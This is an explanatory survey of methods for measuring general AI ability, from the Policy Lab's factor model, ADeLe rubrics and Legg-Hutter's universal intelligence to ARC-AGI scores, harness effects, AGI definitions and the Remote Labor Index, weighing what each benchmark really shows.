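The most secure result is that more than one axis is needed. The lab tested how well each version of the model predicted scores it hadn't seen, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave those scores. The one-axis version did about 1,000 points worse than the four-axis version, and the three-axis version did 191 points worse. Leaving out the ordering assumptions lowered the total by only about 107 points, so the case against a single axis barely depends on them. Four may not be the right number, though, because the lab compared it only with one and three.

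The result on scientific tests also holds up, since the four odd runs hardly changed people's position on that axis. In the raw scores, the best models beat experts on GPQA Diamond, and on WMDP they beat them by 87.5% to 60.5% in biology and 80.9% to 43.3% in chemistry. The lab itself thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

The lab's placements on the scientific knowledge axis go further than these scores and are hard to believe. The lab reports that every model since 2023 is above the human groups on this axis, but GPT-4 scored far below the experts on GPQA in 2023. Perhaps the fit attributes part of the experts' GPQA scores to other abilities, such as fluid intelligence, which lowers their position on this axis. Each axis estimates only one of the abilities behind a test score, so a higher position on the science axis doesn't always mean a higher score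 on a science test.

All ten runs put the best models below experts on fluid intelligence, but none of the expert groups in the data had taken any of the three puzzle tests that define the axis. Their positions on it are estimated from their scores on other kinds of test and the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists. The lab's forecasts that models will reach domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 therefore rely on these estimates.

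The comparison on agentic work is the weakest of the three. The lab had no human scores for the benchmarks that define the axis. The most relevant human score it had was 72.4% on OSWorld's everyday computer tasks, from students who weren't familiar with the software.

### Rating the questions instead

The Policy Lab's axes are derived from the scores, so they change whenever someone adds models or benchmarks. An alternative is to define the abilities in advance, then rate how much of each one a question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

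ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. The last rubric exists because test makers often make questions harder by adding more easy work. For example, ten simple sums marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic.

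Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three examples per level. In one psychology test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest the test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, because rating them by hand would have taken too long. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 of the question-and-rubric pairs themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o's ratings are therefore consistent with how the authors read their own rubrics, but agreement with outside raters would be a stronger test.

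A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science using the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve, which crosses 50% at 4.3.

The ability score depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama's average score on those questions was 62%. If someone copied the 699 hardest ones 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level wouldn't change, so the ability score would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change it either, because Llama's answers are enough to calculate it.

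The method is less reliable when questions make several demands at once. A question rated 5 for logic and 1 for everything else counts the same on the logic scale as a question rated 5 for everything, though the second is surely harder. If the logic questions in the collection also need a lot of knowledge, a model with gaps in its knowledge will look worse at logic. Estimates above 5 are extrapolations, because the scale stops there and the collection has very few good questions at the top. Half the weight in each fitted curve comes from an artificial point at level 20, where Zhou and colleagues assume that success is impossible.

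### Predicting success on a new task

Once someone has rated a new question, a program can predict whether a model will get it right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using that model's successes and failures on the rated questions. The predictor's only inputs for each question are the 18 ratings and the chance of a wrong guess.

They measured the predictor's accuracy with AUROC. This is the chance that, given one random question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones, and compares the ratings with two predictors that use a question's text.

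| Questions to predict | Ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings matter most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where word averages become useless. On left-out benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. ADeLe's predictors can also predict results on a benchmark that no model has taken, because they don't need other models' answers to gauge how hard a task is, as Krumdick and colleagues' program did.

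Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, published after the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks. This figure probably comes from the paper's 2025 version, where predictions for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.88 on questions from familiar tasks. AUROC isn't the share of predictions that are correct. On left-out benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83. Guessing that GPT-4o would get every question right would have been correct 71% of the time, but would have an AUROC of 0.5.

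On left-out benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while Llama 3.1 405B's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Zhou and colleagues think such drops happen mainly because their 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands. They add that the collection has too few very hard questions to challenge the strongest models, and o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. Researchers can always add a level 6 to the scales, but scores on the questions can still saturate, and by late 2026 the best models were far ahead of o1.

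Prediction may also need fewer than eighteen scales, since six of them predicted about as well as the full set. The other twelve may still help explain failures, but they add little when predicting them.

### Levels set by the world's population

Comparing people with models on an ADeLe scale requires knowing how people perform at each level. Zhou and colleagues intended each step up to cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about ten, with about 3% succeeding at level 2 and about 3 in 10,000 at level 4. Success at level 4 would then be equally rare on every scale. But this was a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, and nobody had tested it.

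Romero and colleagues tested the scale with published results from school exams and reasoning tests, including PISA and TIMSS, two international surveys of pupils. They rated the questions with ADeLe and compared the ratings with the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. That share should fall by a factor of 10 with each level, and this factor is called the scale's base.

| Scale | Base | Fall in the share who succeed, from level 1 to level 4 |
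|---|---|---|
| As designed | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Length of the task | 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 4-fold |

Level 4 comprehension is therefore far more common among people than level 4 attention. When the 18 raw abilities are plotted side by side, as Zhou and colleagues do, a model's highest point isn't necessarily its greatest strength relative to people. After the correction, Romero and colleagues found that current models are stronger in knowledge than in other abilities, compared with people. The Policy Lab reached a similar result with a different method.

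Some of the bases are doubtful. On the scale for understanding other minds, the fitted line predicts that people do better on questions rated as harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of hard questions on that scale.

The larger assumption concerns how "the world's population" would score. No one has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the result. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took PISA could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The prompt gives the model the question, this figure and a description of the pupils, and asks what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

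The researchers checked the method by giving the language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asking them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. On a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own unadjusted result.

On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted results were off by about 13. Three of the five language models did worse than no adjustment, and the other two barely did better. These averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but they give little reason to trust the adjustment. The estimates also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted results did. The correlation was moderately good, about 0.59, for a group of countries that included the United States, England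 and Australia, but most people live outside that group. For a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, which is no better than random.

Even good results on TIMSS would have shown only that the method can generalize from some pupils to all pupils. Generalizing from pupils to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and there is no data to check it against. Romero and colleagues' population also includes babies and people with dementia, so "above the average human" is an easier target on their scale than it sounds. They suggest also placing particular groups on the scales, so that a model can be compared with, say, working engineers.

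In their approach, the meaning of a level doesn't depend on which models exist or which people were easy to recruit. But the approach works only if the tasks that the rubrics rate as harder are also the ones people fail more often. A visual puzzle that 98% of graduates solve belongs near the bottom of any scale based on human success, even if the rubric for abstract reasoning would put it near the top. Neither study had to deal with such a case, because ADeLe covers only text and Romero and colleagues left out every question that needs a picture.

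## Tests built to measure general intelligence

The Policy Lab and the ADeLe team started from existing questions and worked out which abilities those questions involve. Other researchers started from a definition of intelligence and asked what a score would have to measure. The two best-known definitions differ on whether to credit a system for what it can do or for how efficiently it learned to do it.

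### Reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on a survey of some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number showing how well things are going. In one example, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch to guessing two.

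Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

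The table shows three invented environments and two agents.

| Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.119 | 0.094 |

Agent A wins, although B does far better in two of the three. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) repeats the common objection that the formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems and uses simplicity where a tester would want a measure of difficulty. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because there are infinitely many environments with no limit on their complexity, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains.

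Nobody can calculate Υ for any real system. The sum has infinitely many terms, and we can't calculate even one of the weights, because each depends on the length of the shortest program for an environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to check that no shorter program produces the same thing. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. The weights also depend on the programming language. If a change of language makes one environment's shortest program ten bits longer, that environment's weight falls about a thousandfold.

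A practical version needs a substitute for K, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests a measure that also counts the program's running time. The formula is still useful as a possible definition of "general". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the agent that would score highest, Hutter's AIXI, which is also incomputable.

### Skill, and what it cost to learn

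Υ doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its abilities. An agent with good moves for a thousand games built in gets the same credit as one that works them out by playing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, objects to this kind of credit because developers can reach any level of skill on a task they know in advance, by building knowledge of it into the system or by training on unlimited data, and a high score then reflects that knowledge or data.

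For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In outline, his measure is

intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a stated range of tasks. Suppose two people who have never played a card game both end up winning 80% of their matches, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores, but by this measure the first is far more intelligent. The "difficulty of generalising" is there because a new game that closely resembles an old one is little evidence of anything.

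Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about scale. They want one absolute scale for people, animals and machines, while he thinks intelligence exists only relative to a range of tasks. He compares it with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups correlate, so one could extract a general factor, as Spearman did for school marks, but even the fittest person can't function on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

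Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence should use tasks that people can do and compare machines with people. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency but expresses doubt that it covers everything people mean by the word.

### ARC-AGI: coloured grids

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows two to six pairs of small grids of coloured squares. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of such rules, including completing a pattern, letting objects fall as if under gravity, and deleting everything except the largest shape. The rule changes with every task. Solving a task requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge,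 which infants seem to have, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that small numbers can be compared.

A random guess has almost no chance of being right, because a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible answers. According to the Policy Lab, average adults score 77% on the first version of the test, and science and engineering graduates score 98%.

The second version, from 2025, is harder. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), untrained people can solve all its tasks, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. If ten people each had an even chance of solving any given task, each would score about 50%, but about 99.9% of the tasks would be solved by at least one of them.

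ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also limits cost. Its competition entries get $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds more than a thousandfold difference in efficiency between systems of similar accuracy.

The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents per task. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had reached 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Chen's system ran offline, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026).

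Large commercial models, which don't have to meet the competition's limit, score higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the original, so both versions are close to saturation. Models from Google and Anthropic also score exactly 98.5% on the original, which suggests that all of these models fail the same task or two.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

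The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, has 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game, not counting any thinking between moves.

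A system's score on one level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. A very low score can therefore come from failing the games or from winning them with many more actions than the baseline. At launch, all the leading models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

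Those two numbers overstate the rise because the harness also changed. ARC Prize's standard harness carries over only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
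| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI produced the 38.3% itself. *Results* lists no harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the score is so far above the model's standard score that it presumably came from an adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely quoted comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two columns. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none".

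Which column is fairer depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to play with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. But human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and the standard harness doesn't let the model do this. Chollet now accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers, if the company didn't develop them for the test and the cost is reported clearly.

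Sources also differ on the human baseline. In March, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median of only those players who completed a level, out of about 500 members of the public. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player 30, an AI that needs 40 scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. Still, Astra's lead is too large for this difference to erase. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

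People are far cheaper, however. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which exceeded the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. Since 25 of the 135 games are public, the hidden set contains at most 110, so the run cost at least $170 a game.

### What people infer from the rise

At the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* supports this by arguing that the games, like real-world tasks, require handling novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. Astra's notes are consistent with this argument. In one game it invented a shorthand for the positions of the objects and the controls that move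 them, then used it to plan its moves.

ARC Prize nevertheless says that Astra is not a general intelligence, because the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. Before any model did well on the test, ARC Prize had said that saturating it wouldn't prove general intelligence. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

Critics doubt that the scores measure anything as broad as general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The best evidence is a small Cognizant model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of a public set of first-version tasks, roughly the score of an average adult, though it can't read text. On the second version it scored only 17%, so the harder puzzles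 did reveal some of the difference between the model and people. But a person's score is informative because the person has hardly practised these puzzles, and the same score means much less from a system trained on them.

Similar practice may explain part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that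 kind of game, though it can't show what Anthropic did.

Chollet's own definition of intelligence strongly supports the critics, because it divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience gained inside the game. In his 2019 paper, he says that testers should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than people have at birth. Every large language model has such priors, and so do adult players, many of whom have spent years on video games. A stricter test would compare systems with known training histories, but the companies keep those secret.

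### Ten abilities, as an average or as a profile

Other researchers try to cover the whole range of human abilities instead of finding one task that isolates learning. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems with a single percentage. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification in the psychology of intelligence. The abilities, worth ten points each, include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new things.

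GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for long-term memory storage.

The equal weights are a choice, and if memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or 52%. A more serious objection is that an average hides gaps because, as in the Policy Lab's formula, a strong ability makes up for a weak one. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90%, yet it couldn't remember today's work tomorrow. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point themselves and advise readers to look at the ten separate scores as well.

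Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties instead of giving a single number. Shane Legg, who wrote the formula for Υ with Hutter, is a co-author. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight.

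Under the protocol, testers give the system several kinds of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the results. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The sample should match the population's make-up, except that everyone in it has at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, the testers report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms, so the result is a profile of ten percentiles.

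A percentile doesn't require an interval scale, because it depends only on whether the system did better or worse than each person. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing points on a memory test with points on a reasoning test. But a percentile can't show how large a system's lead is, and it stops being informative once the system beats everyone. Burnell and colleagues single out systems that score above the median person on all ten faculties. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet this standard.

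Little of this has happened yet. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics on new tests. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown how a weakness in one faculty affects performance on real tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models, but mostly without testing people on the same items. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust human comparisons, but their own work will also lack one until somebody recruits the human sample.

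### Paid work as an outside check

Psychologists judge an intelligence test partly by whether it predicts outcomes outside the test, such as success at school or work. For AI, one such outcome is whether clients would accept a model's work in place of a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures this with 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, product design and games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents get the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

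In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By then the best models were scoring about 90% on MMLU and had outscored PhD holders on GPQA. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Exam scores may overstate general ability. Exams pose short, fully specified questions with one right answer, while clients give vague briefs for work involving many files that have to fit together. Exams also don't test some abilities, such as noticing that a video looks wrong. Even METR's time horizon, which is based on practical tasks, would have been a poor predictor of performance on the freelance projects. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Assuming a slope of 1, that implies about a 17% chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task, several times the best agent's success rate on those projects.

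The other interpretation is that both kinds of test belong on one scale, with paid work much harder. The curve behind Epoch's index can reproduce the numbers. Suppose the best model gained 16 points between the two dates, which is roughly the recent pace, and that an exam and the Remote Labor Index both have a slope of 0.2, close to that of the first ARC-AGI. If the exam's difficulty is 130 and the Remote Labor Index's is 168, a model at 150 scores 98% on the exam and about 3% on the Remote Labor Index. A model at 166 scores 99.9% and 40%. Exam scores could therefore barely change while success at paid work rises sharply, without any change in the kind of abilities the model has.

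If long projects were chains of exam-sized steps, small differences in agents' reliability would grow with each step, as they may in METR's longer tasks. Two agents with almost the same exam score could then differ widely on paid work.

Results for the models of November 2026 don't clearly fit the one-scale reading. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21% on the freelance projects, half of Fable 5.2's score. On the assumed slope of 0.2, that is a gap of about five index points. If ARC-AGI-2 had a similar slope, Astra should score about 85% there against Fable 5.2's 93.8%, but GPT-6 scored 95.0%. On ARC-AGI-3, the order depends on the harness. Astra leads with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 leads without it. Anthropic ran the freelance comparison itself, and its choice of harness and effort could account for some of the gap. One pair of models is little evidence, and Zhu's finding that a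 plain average of other benchmarks predicts economic ones quite well supports the one-scale reading.

People's scores fit a single scale less well than models' scores do. The freelancers pass the Remote Labor Index by definition, since their work is the standard, but most of them would presumably fail GPQA, as highly educated people from other fields did. The models of October 2025 passed GPQA but failed the Remote Labor Index. Part of this difference arises because the index pools the work of many freelancers, each of whom did only the kind of project they specialise in. An animator asked for architectural drawings might do no better than the 2025 agents. Nobody seems to have given one person the whole set of projects.
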